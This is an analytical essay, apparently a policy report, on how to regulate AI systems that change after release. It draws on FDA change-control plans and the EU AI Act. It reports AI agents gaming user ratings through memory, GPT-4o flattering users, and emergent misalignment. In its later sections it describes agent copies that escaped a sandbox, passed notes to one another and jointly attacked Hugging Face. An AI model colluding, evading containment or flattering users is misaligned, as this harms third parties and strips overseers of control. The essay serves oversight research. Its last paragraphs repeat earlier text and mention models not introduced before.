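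Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 short histories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent that had learned to soothe people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Leading models given these histories took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without them. Because the researchers wrote the histories to mislead, that rate is weak evidence of how often models would fail this way in ordinary use.

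A frozen model would probably behave the same way if someone pasted the same histories into its conversation. With storage-based learning, however, the agent writes the text itself and reads it again later, perhaps without anyone checking it. The fault is at least removable. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that attacks on an agent succeeded much less often after its harmful memories were removed. Shao and colleagues tried a milder measure, telling their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

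Memory probably also explains Tallam's result, in which 68% of a change in behaviour remained after the agent got its old self-description back. The agent's stored memories came from users who rewarded speed and confidence. With these memories in place, it kept giving decisive answers on matters such as suspicious payments and security patches, even though the restored self-description included an instruction to be careful. It may simply have been doing what those users wanted. The experiment was small, and one OpenAI model scored answers written by another.

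Tallam then ran a larger pilot on ten tasks, with one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It measured how far the answers had moved from the originals, without using a model as judge. Restoring the old self-description left the answers almost 80% as far from the originals in meaning as they had been before. But the memory consisted of short technical questions and answers, and the OpenAI model's answers had shrunk from about 1,580 characters to 575, so the models may just have been copying a brief style.

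Neither experiment combined restoring the self-description with clearing the memory. With fixed weights, doing both would give the model its original input again and so undo the change completely. But to do both, a developer has to find every place where the agent has stored something, which may be difficult if it has copied notes to other agents.

### Failures from one-off retraining

Several well-known failures came from one-time changes by a developer, after which the weights stayed fixed. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

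The training had included a new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and other changes had looked useful separately, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse.

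The update passed its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

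This was a discrete update. The model did not learn from users after release, so a tier for systems that do would not have covered it. Flattery was also not a new kind of failure. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk, so the company could have written a test for it.

The episode still matters for live training because it weakens the argument that users will expose a model's faults. The trial users liked the flattering version. If a company retrained a model on the same kind of ratings every five hours, the model could become a little more flattering each time while its satisfaction scores rose.

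Emergent misalignment was much harder to foresee. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no such answers, and the rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

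Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the apparent intention behind the code. The result is one of the best examples of a novel failure, and it shows why testing only the skill a developer is training can be dangerous.

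*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of the coding task. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about early stopping, because the smaller model they studied kept improving at the task after misalignment began to appear.

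Early stopping is also less use for a system that is supposed to keep learning, unless its developer bounds the total change.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to minor features of the training data. Differences in answer length accounted for most of the almost immediate cure that a few good examples seemed to produce in a misaligned model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on 13 training datasets. The average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour, and the two newest models changed least.

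That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models are immune. The training method may not have reached much of the network in the model that scored 0.001. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so another run might give different results.

Reading the training data may not reveal that it could make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned. A company that trains on whatever its users submit could take in such data without knowing it.

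Microsoft's chatbot Tay, often cited as proof that learning from the public is dangerous, is better evidence of what hostile users will try than of how a learning system fails. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had led it to post racist and abusive messages. Some of these came from a feature that repeated whatever a user told it to say, which requires no learning.

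### Frozen models in long conversations

A model can also become less safe without any lasting change. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, then, after many more messages, give an answer that broke its safety rules.

This failure involves only in-context learning, so a scheme based on learning after release would put such a chatbot in its lowest tier, even though the failure could lead to someone's death. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that people can deliberately use long conversations to weaken a model's refusals.

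Developers can reduce this problem without letting the model learn from users. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI said its newer model GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that helps ChatGPT notice risks that emerge over time.

Agents that work alone for long periods raise a similar concern. OpenAI found that an internal model built for such work behaved in unwanted ways that its release tests had missed.

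Long conversations and lasting memory probably cause some of the same problems, because both make the model respond to a growing amount of text that its testers never saw.

### Faster improvement and repair

Learning also makes systems more useful, and sometimes safer. In *SEABench*, learning raised task completion in eight of the nine combinations of a model and a part of the system it could change. The exception was Kimi K2.5, whose completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points after it changed its own tools.

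The strongest safety argument for learning after release is that it can fix faults quickly. In the year before the flattery episode, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, about one every ten weeks. A fault that needed retraining might have gone unfixed for that long, whereas Cursor can release a retrained model in five hours. Storage-based learning can be faster still. If a user tells an assistant that a colleague has left the company, it can immediately stop writing to the old address.

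But somebody has to notice the fault first. With the flattering GPT-4o, that took about three days, and restoring the old version took one more. Restoring it in five hours would have shortened the episode from about four days to a little over three. Cursor's engineers also had to work out why Composer was asking so many questions and then change the reward. Until they did, further training made the fault worse.

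### Which failures need learning

Most of the harms in these studies also occur in systems that do not learn after release, but learning often changes how long the harmful behaviour lasts, how quickly it develops, or how the system arrives at it.

| Failure | Simplest known cause | What learning after release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards weaken | A long conversation with a frozen model | The change can carry over into later conversations |
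| The model flatters users | One update by the developer | Frequent updates could increase it gradually |
| Narrow training causes broad misalignment | One round of fine-tuning | Training may have no natural stopping point |
| A lesson from one task causes harm in an unrelated later one | Stored notes, instructions or tools | This failure needs lasting learning |
| The model games rewards from live users | Repeated weight updates from use | This failure needs weight-based learning |

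Only the last two failures depend on learning after release, and frozen systems can fail in similar ways. A model can game its rewards before release, and it can misapply something from early in a long conversation. But a frozen system can't turn a refund on Monday into a rule that it follows with a different customer on Thursday.

The sandbox runs Pacchiardi and colleagues propose could reveal that kind of failure, but only if they are long enough. A 40-round test of the customer-service agent would have ended before the agent learned to give refunds to get good ratings.

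## How medical-device rules handle software that changes

A regulator can ask a developer which changes it wants to make to a system and allow only those, rather than use long sandbox runs to predict how the system will change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has worked on this approach since 2019. A manufacturer can now get the FDA's approval for a list of future changes before its product goes on sale, provided it also sets out the tests each change must pass.

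### Device classes and locked algorithms

FDA puts medical devices into three classes by intended use and risk. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* describes how the agency applies the same approach to software. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, reach the market without a review. For most Class II devices, the manufacturer must show in an application called a 510(k) that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can enter Class I or II through the De Novo route.

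Whether software learns does not directly affect how it is classified. FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, uses an international scheme that places software in categories I to IV based on how serious the patient's condition is and what the software's output is used for. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is in category IV, while software that only informs care for a non-serious condition is in category I.

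The FDA put learning on a separate scale. A locked algorithm does not change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan might get different results in January and June. Many chatbots would not meet the definition of locked, even with frozen weights, because they choose their words partly at random.

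A locked and an adaptive version of the same eye-screening program would therefore be in the same class, and the FDA would expect similar evidence that each one works. After approval, the manufacturer of the adaptive version would also need permission for how the program may change.

### From a discussion paper to a law

Until 2019, FDA typically authorised only locked algorithms, and manufacturers usually had to apply again to retrain one. FDA's discussion paper proposed letting manufacturers submit two documents with their first application. One would describe the planned changes, which FDA pictured as a "region of potential changes" around the original device. The other would describe how the manufacturer would make and test those changes.

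FDA warned that it might need new legal powers to approve software changes in advance. Congress provided them in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now make a significant change without a new application if the device keeps its original intended use and the change follows a "predetermined change control plan" that FDA has already approved.

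The resulting rules are narrower than the 2019 proposal. One example in the proposal was software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves urgent cases up the radiologist's queue. Once the software became accurate enough, the manufacturer could have let it alert nurses too, without another review. FDA's December 2024 guidance used the same kind of software as an example, but the planned changes only raised its sensitivity and added support for more X-ray machines. FDA explained that most changes to a device's approved uses would be difficult for it to assess in advance.

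FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025 with the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, although section 515C is. Manufacturers have to carry out their plans within their quality systems, and new rules for those systems, based mostly on the international standard ISO 13485, took effect in February 2026. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar. Separate guidance that would extend change-control plans to devices without AI was still a draft in May 2026.

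### What goes into a plan

A change-control plan starts with a description of each change. FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. "Improve the model" would be too vague, but "retrain on more scans from the same kinds of patient to reduce false alarms" could be acceptable. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device.

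The next part, the modification protocol, covers where new data will come from and how the manufacturer will retrain the model, test it, release the update, and inform users. The protocol sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the test results. The test data must stay separate from the training data. If a new version fails for a reason the manufacturer cannot resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning devices to an earlier version.

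Finally, in the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests deal with those risks. It also has to consider how one change affects another and what happens if it makes all of them. This could reveal combined effects like the one behind GPT-4o's flattery.

The manufacturer must say whether software will make the changes automatically or a person will take part. FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, but it treats them as more complex and suggests limiting how far they can go. The manufacturer must also distinguish global changes, which are the same on every device, from local ones, which adapt a device to a particular hospital or patient. It must explain which local conditions justify any local changes.

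A new application is likely to be necessary if a significant change is missing from the plan, or if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. FDA gives hypothetical examples of both:

| Device | Allowed under its plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | A claim to predict that a patient will become unstable |
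| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on more phones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a particular group of patients at certain sites | The same retraining, if the manufacturer judges the results against a different standard |
| Feeding-tube software | Higher sensitivity and more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

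The patient monitor is the most relevant example for novel failures, although the unexpected result is a good one. The manufacturer retrains the model to detect instability better and finds that it can now predict instability before it starts. Nobody planned this ability, and the tests in the plan can't show whether doctors should rely on it. The manufacturer discovers the ability only because someone looks beyond the planned measurements.

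If a manufacturer ignores an approved plan, FDA would generally treat the device as "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the agency to seize products or seek a court order.

### Small losses that tests miss

Suppose a manufacturer sells a model that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its plan allows retraining for a new camera if the model's sensitivity, the share of diseased patients it detects, stays above 85%. In a test of 500 diseased patients, the original model detects 450, or 90%. The 95% margin of error is:

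1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 500) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The true figure could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 87.4% to 92.6%. If retraining for the new camera reduces true sensitivity to 89%, the test probably won't detect the drop. Reducing the margin of error to one percentage point would take about 3,500 patients with the disease. If one in ten people screened has the disease, the manufacturer would have to examine about 35,000 people to find them.

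A one-point loss in sensitivity may be acceptable if it lets more clinics use the model. But if ten updates each lose one point, sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and the model misses 100 of every 500 diseased patients instead of 50. As with Composer's editing rate, all ten updates could pass if each version were compared only with the last. A fixed minimum would work better. If the whole margin of error had to be above 85%, the model would typically fail when its sensitivity reached 87%, after three one-point losses.

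Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. A new drug passes a trial because it is only slightly worse than the existing one, then becomes the standard for the next new drug, and so on. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical software. They expected a greater risk than with drugs because software changes so quickly. A manufacturer could cause the decline without intending any harm, just because it wants a simpler or cheaper model that uses fewer measurements.

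In Feng and colleagues' main simulation of decline, the first model had a sensitivity of about 79% and a similar specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. The approval rule allowed losses of up to 5 points if the other measure improved, so each step looked reasonable. When the rule compared each proposal only with the last approved version, it approved about nine updates over 200 rounds, and both measures fell to about 72%. When each proposal had to pass against every version approved so far, both stayed at about 78%.

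Comparing new versions only with the original has a different weakness, because a version can lose much of the progress made since the original and still pass. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for a while, then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original had a sensitivity of 70%. Sensitivity ended at 75% under a rule that used only the original for comparison, and at 80% under rules that also used later versions.

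The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. This should prevent a large fall below the original standard, but gains could still disappear slowly. A model that had improved from 80% to 90% might return to 80% one point at a time without ever being noticeably worse than its predecessor, or any worse than the original. Comparing each new version with the best one so far as well would reveal this decline.

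### An error budget for updates

Bad updates can also pass by luck. If each bad proposal has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that submits 20 of them has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). Feng and colleagues' second remedy is to limit the expected number of bad approvals over a period, which they set at 0.2 in any 15 rounds. Each test uses part of this allowance, so a manufacturer that proposes many updates faces stricter tests. The manufacturer regains allowance as old tests drop out of the period and, in a more generous version, when it shows that a new model is clearly better.

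Strict tests delay good updates. In a simulation where models improved as data accumulated, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92%. Policies with an error budget averaged about 83% because they took longer to approve improvements, and never updating gave 57%. Every policy that allowed updates reached about 95% by the end. In this case, patients would have been far better off with cautious updates than with a model that never changed.

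The result depends on patients and equipment staying much the same. When Feng and colleagues made conditions change so that the better version later became the worse one, the error budget no longer protected patients. Sensitivity averaged 69%, compared with 71% for a model that never changed. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval rules that can handle such shifts.

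Feng and colleagues also doubt that automatic rules can control errors indefinitely without holding back too many improvements. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. An AI developer could similarly run quick tests on every update and schedule an occasional full evaluation regardless of their results.

### How manufacturers use change-control plans

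Change-control plans are still uncommon. Of 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of these were for radiology. By mid-2025, FDA had authorised over 1,247 AI devices in total (*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*), many of them before plans were available.

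None of these devices appears to learn continuously while doctors use it. In late 2024, the trade news site Healthcare Dive cited an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device. FDA's rules allow for automatic learning, but manufacturers have so far used the plans for updates that their own staff prepare and test. Experience with medical devices is therefore much better evidence about planned retraining than about continual learning.

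Fibresolve is one of the few devices with published details of an update. It analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs, and helps doctors distinguish it from more than 200 similar diseases. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and uses the first model when that information is missing. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

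The new version detected 37 of the 83 and the old one 34, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, because only the 10 or so patients on whom the versions disagreed could affect the difference. Even so, the 95% range for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 percentage points to a gain of 9.1.

The plan required the developers to show that the new version was less than 10 points worse. That is a wide margin for a test with 41% sensitivity, and the losses could add up over several updates. Fibresolve's plan also set fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, but the device could still lose about a quarter of its sensitivity before reaching the minimum. Testing every version on the same 300 patients may also lead developers to gradually tailor the model to them. FDA asks manufacturers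 who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

### A fixed model in a different hospital

A plan for controlling changes doesn't help when a model never changes but doesn't suit the hospital using it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, used data from patients in three health systems to develop a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and sold it to hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system.

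Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at the alert level the hospital used. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would give 50%.

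The model had not learned anything, harmful or otherwise, since Epic built it. Differences between hospitals probably explain some of the gap, as does the way Epic measured success. Epic's developers had identified sepsis partly from billing records, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria. A model can look better than it is if it learns to recognise patients whom doctors have already begun to treat.

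Covid-19 later affected the same model more directly. When the disease reached the United States in 2020, many patients had symptoms that resemble those of sepsis. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The model's weights were the same in April as in January.

A tier based only on how a system learns would have treated Epic's model as low risk. Mandatory testing at each hospital and continued checks of its alerts would have found the problem even if no one had predicted its cause. FDA moved toward this approach in a 2025 draft guidance, which discusses how manufacturers should monitor changes in the data a device receives after release (*From Bench to Bedside*).

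Letting a fixed model change may also correct its failures. The health news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised its sepsis model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. In FDA's terms, this would be a local change. It should make the model fit each hospital better, but hundreds of versions then need testing, and a small hospital may see too few sepsis cases to test its own version properly.

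### The EU's rules on changes

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, a class defined by what a system is for. The class includes AI that screens job applicants or assesses people for loans, and AI in many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. A system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation, because these do not count as substantial modifications.

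This resembles an FDA change-control plan, but FDA reviews those plans itself. Under the AI Act, an outside body normally assesses the riskier medical devices, while most providers of systems for uses such as hiring can do their own assessment. Those providers could decide both which changes to plan for and whether the plan was good enough.

The Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns from later. Suppose a sepsis model correctly warns doctors about a patient, who gets antibiotics and never develops the condition. The hospital's records show an alert but no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. If the model trains on thousands of such records, it may learn to ignore the kind of patients it had been helping.

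A hospital could reduce it by recording which alerts led to treatment and leaving those cases out of training, or by having doctors judge whether the patient had been in danger. But the patients who remain in the data may be unusual, and doctors may disagree.

These provisions are largely untested. The Act was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year.

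### Whether general-purpose AI could use such plans

Change-control plans work best for a product with one job and a reliable way to check the answer. An eye specialist can examine a patient to check whether the retinal model was right. A general-purpose assistant might help one user plan a funeral and another write tax software, and an update meant to improve the second task could affect the first. Its developer could not list all its uses, let alone set a pass mark for each.

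The FDA also expects manufacturers to test features that a change isn't supposed to affect. Such tests could have caught the hostility that GPT-4o developed after training on insecure code. A retinal model has few other features to test, but a general-purpose model has no obvious limit to them, so its developer would have to test a broad sample and accept missing some side effects.

Frequent updates are another difficulty. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. At that rate, Feng and colleagues' limit of 0.2 bad approvals in 15 rounds would allow an average of up to 23 bad approvals a year. Reducing this to one a year would require a limit about 23 times lower, which would mean much larger tests or fewer updates. Medical manufacturers have mostly avoided the problem by updating rarely.

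Storage-based learning is harder still to fit into FDA's approach. An assistant that writes notes about each user changes automatically and locally, and there may be millions of different copies. FDA permits both automatic and local changes in principle, but there is no authorised adaptive device to study, so nobody can say how well its reviewers would handle the combination.

Several parts of the method would still be useful for general-purpose AI. A developer can set its tests and pass marks before training an update. It can keep the original model and the best later version for comparison, and set a limit on total drift. It can also ask for approval of a type of update before building one, whereas the UN's vehicle rules have manufacturers assess each update once they know what is in it.

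A narrower product, such as a shop's customer-service agent that learns by writing notes, could come closer to a full plan. Its plan might allow notes about products, delivery times and customers' preferred language, but require a person to approve any new tool and any note about who qualifies for a refund. After every 1,000 new notes, the developer would run a fixed set of conversations and compare the results with the original agent's.

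A plan of this kind could have stopped the refund habit in Shao and colleagues' experiment, even if the shop had not foreseen that particular failure. Any significant change that isn't on the plan's list needs a review, even if nobody has thought of a way it could cause harm. With a list of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, anything not listed gets no special attention.

The protection depends on sorting the notes correctly. A note such as "This customer values quick solutions" looks like a harmless preference, but the agent might treat it as a reason to offer a refund. Software that checks only the subject of each note would let it through, so the shop would also need a refund limit that the agent's notes cannot change.

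## Which trigger would have warned of the failures of 2026

Change-control plans, like most of the rules compared so far, are designed for products that are on sale or soon will be. The best-documented AI incident of 2026 mainly involved a model that nobody meant to sell. In July, OpenAI models left their isolated environment during cybersecurity tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The important question for safety tiers is what OpenAI could have known about those models beforehand.

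### Two models and six weeks of warnings

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, rates Sol High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. The cheaper related models, Terra and Luna, have the same ratings. In August, OpenAI repeated that it had rated Sol's cyber abilities High, not Critical.

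The other model, a prototype, did most of the damage. OpenAI describes it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as an internal research model comparable in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research studied the incident at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of the prototype and 5% were copies of Sol. That doesn't prove the prototype behaved worse than Sol, because OpenAI has not said how many copies of each it launched.

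Both models ran with reduced safeguards. This was deliberate, since the tests were supposed to measure the most the models could do.

After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records for similar behaviour and found that, during training that contributed to the prototype, copies had increasingly probed parts of their surroundings they had no reason to touch. Some received rewards for work they had done that way. According to OpenAI's technical report, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between copies stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other copies, rose sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would have missed this rise.

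The copies also learned from one another. They were supposed to work separately, but they left notes that others found and built on. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. The first note asking other copies for help dates from May 12. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the shared notes and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. An outage led to a larger investigation on July 5, but the leaders who handled it did not realize how important the notes were, and testing resumed two days later. The break-in began on July 11, more than six weeks after the internal team's observation.

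Cheating on tests is an old problem, and developers isolate test environments because they expect some models to try to leave. But it was new for hundreds of copies with separate tasks to organise a joint attack. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Testers looking only for known failures would probably have examined each copy by itself.

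### High ability, with or without autonomy

A dispute over OpenAI's safeguards had begun months earlier. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High in cybersecurity. Critics accused the company of omitting the misalignment safeguards its Preparedness Framework required, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them. OpenAI replied that these safeguards applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

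Responding to the July break-in, the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that models that had worked by themselves for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

The critics treated High cyber ability as a sufficient trigger, while OpenAI required a second property as well. Requiring both properties flags fewer harmless systems but also misses more dangerous ones. If testers have an 80% chance of recognising each property in a model that has both, and their errors are independent, they will recognise both only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

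OpenAI's reading is reasonable in one respect, because a skilled hacking model is easier to supervise if it stops for instructions every few minutes. But how long a model works on its own depends partly on how long its developer lets it run. In the July tests, some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than any OpenAI product allows. A model that seems to lack long-range autonomy under customers' settings could therefore have plenty of it in OpenAI's own laboratory.

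Some experts went further and told Nolan that the models appeared to have reached Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt development. The Midas Project's founder agreed, but conceded that the wording could be disputed. The threshold refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions about the rating.

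A capability trigger also has a practical problem that the policies' critics had not emphasised. To assign a model to a tier, testers must draw out its most dangerous abilities, usually with some protections turned off. The July incident happened during such a test. When a model can attack its surroundings, testers need strong safeguards in place before they know the result.

### Compute, learning and access in July

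OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, but a model of Sol's size is almost certainly above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That might not have helped, because the EU's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin when a developer puts the model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, and the prototype never reached the market. California's law can apply from the start of training, and it calls for large developers to summarize the risks from internal use. But the summaries come every three months, so they would have been a slow way to learn about notes that appeared in May.

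A trigger based on learning after release would have missed the prototype for the same reason. Yet the incident involved both kinds of learning. Rewards had changed the prototype's weights during training, and the notes acted as a shared memory. OpenAI wiped the notes when it rebuilt the affected service in early July, but copies of the prototype soon set up a new place to leave notes. OpenAI points out that these copies had been trained while the earlier notes existed. Deleting the notes therefore probably did not remove the copies' habit of looking for each other.

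The notes and files could also affect systems that had never contributed to them. On July 19, copies of a different internal model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain access inside OpenAI. A learning trigger would have worked better if it had started with a model's first use of tools and counted anything one copy could leave for another.

Autonomy was the clearest warning sign, because the agents ran code for days without anyone approving their steps. An autonomy scheme like Feng and colleagues' would have placed them at the top level, where the user only observes. Access is harder to score. OpenAI had not given the agents open access to the internet, so a list of their permissions would have looked fairly safe. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) similarly describes how a Meta model hacked an outside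 system after an independent testing company mistakenly left it with internet access. In both cases, what the agents could reach was different from what somebody had intended.

Running time might be a useful trigger by itself because developers can measure it exactly. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of starting something harmful in each hour of work, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 hours is 9.5% (1 − 0.999^100). The real risk may grow faster. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join in, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those tasks were probably impossible, and an agent that keeps trying after every permitted method has failed can only try forbidden ones.

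OpenAI had already had trouble with long-running work. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published the day before the company disclosed its part in the break-in, describes how OpenAI paused staff access to a model that did such work after failures that no existing test covered. The company restored limited access after writing new tests, adding monitoring of whole runs, and giving users more control.

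### A rule based on ability and tools

In August, OpenAI introduced a rule that combines two triggers. OpenAI must monitor all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model has tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, which might have had Critical cyber abilities, the rule covers every use with tools. The rule applies whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

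The monitors examine a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and its actions. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The pause requirement matters as much as the monitoring, since staff received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal use of its strongest models and their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest settings. Its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the break-in. Choosing what to monitor in this way was also a kind of access trigger, and it failed because OpenAI misjudged which settings were riskiest.

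OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, but the company made the estimate knowing what had happened. In its technical report, OpenAI says it aims more widely to monitor all work in which a model is connected to tools. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if staff don't answer an alert soon enough.

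The rule still uses capability to decide which models to monitor, though OpenAI's reasons for slowing down were broader. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted on the blog thezvi. So in practice OpenAI treated propensity as a reason to pause training, although its published tiers depend on capability.

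### Why propensity has to be measured directly

OpenAI's experiments after the break-in suggest that a model's capability doesn't determine its propensity, which is a reason to measure the two separately. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

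Neither capability nor learning after release is likely to explain such a large change, because only the instructions and software differed. Access may explain part of it, if the customer software limits what a model can reach. The instructions probably matter too, since those in OpenAI's coding product encourage the model to stay within bounds.

A system's setup can matter as much as its model. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it. In early experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get, a bigger difference than the one between Astra and Flash. A propensity score therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and a good score for the customer version is weak evidence of how the same model would behave in a laboratory with its safeguards off.

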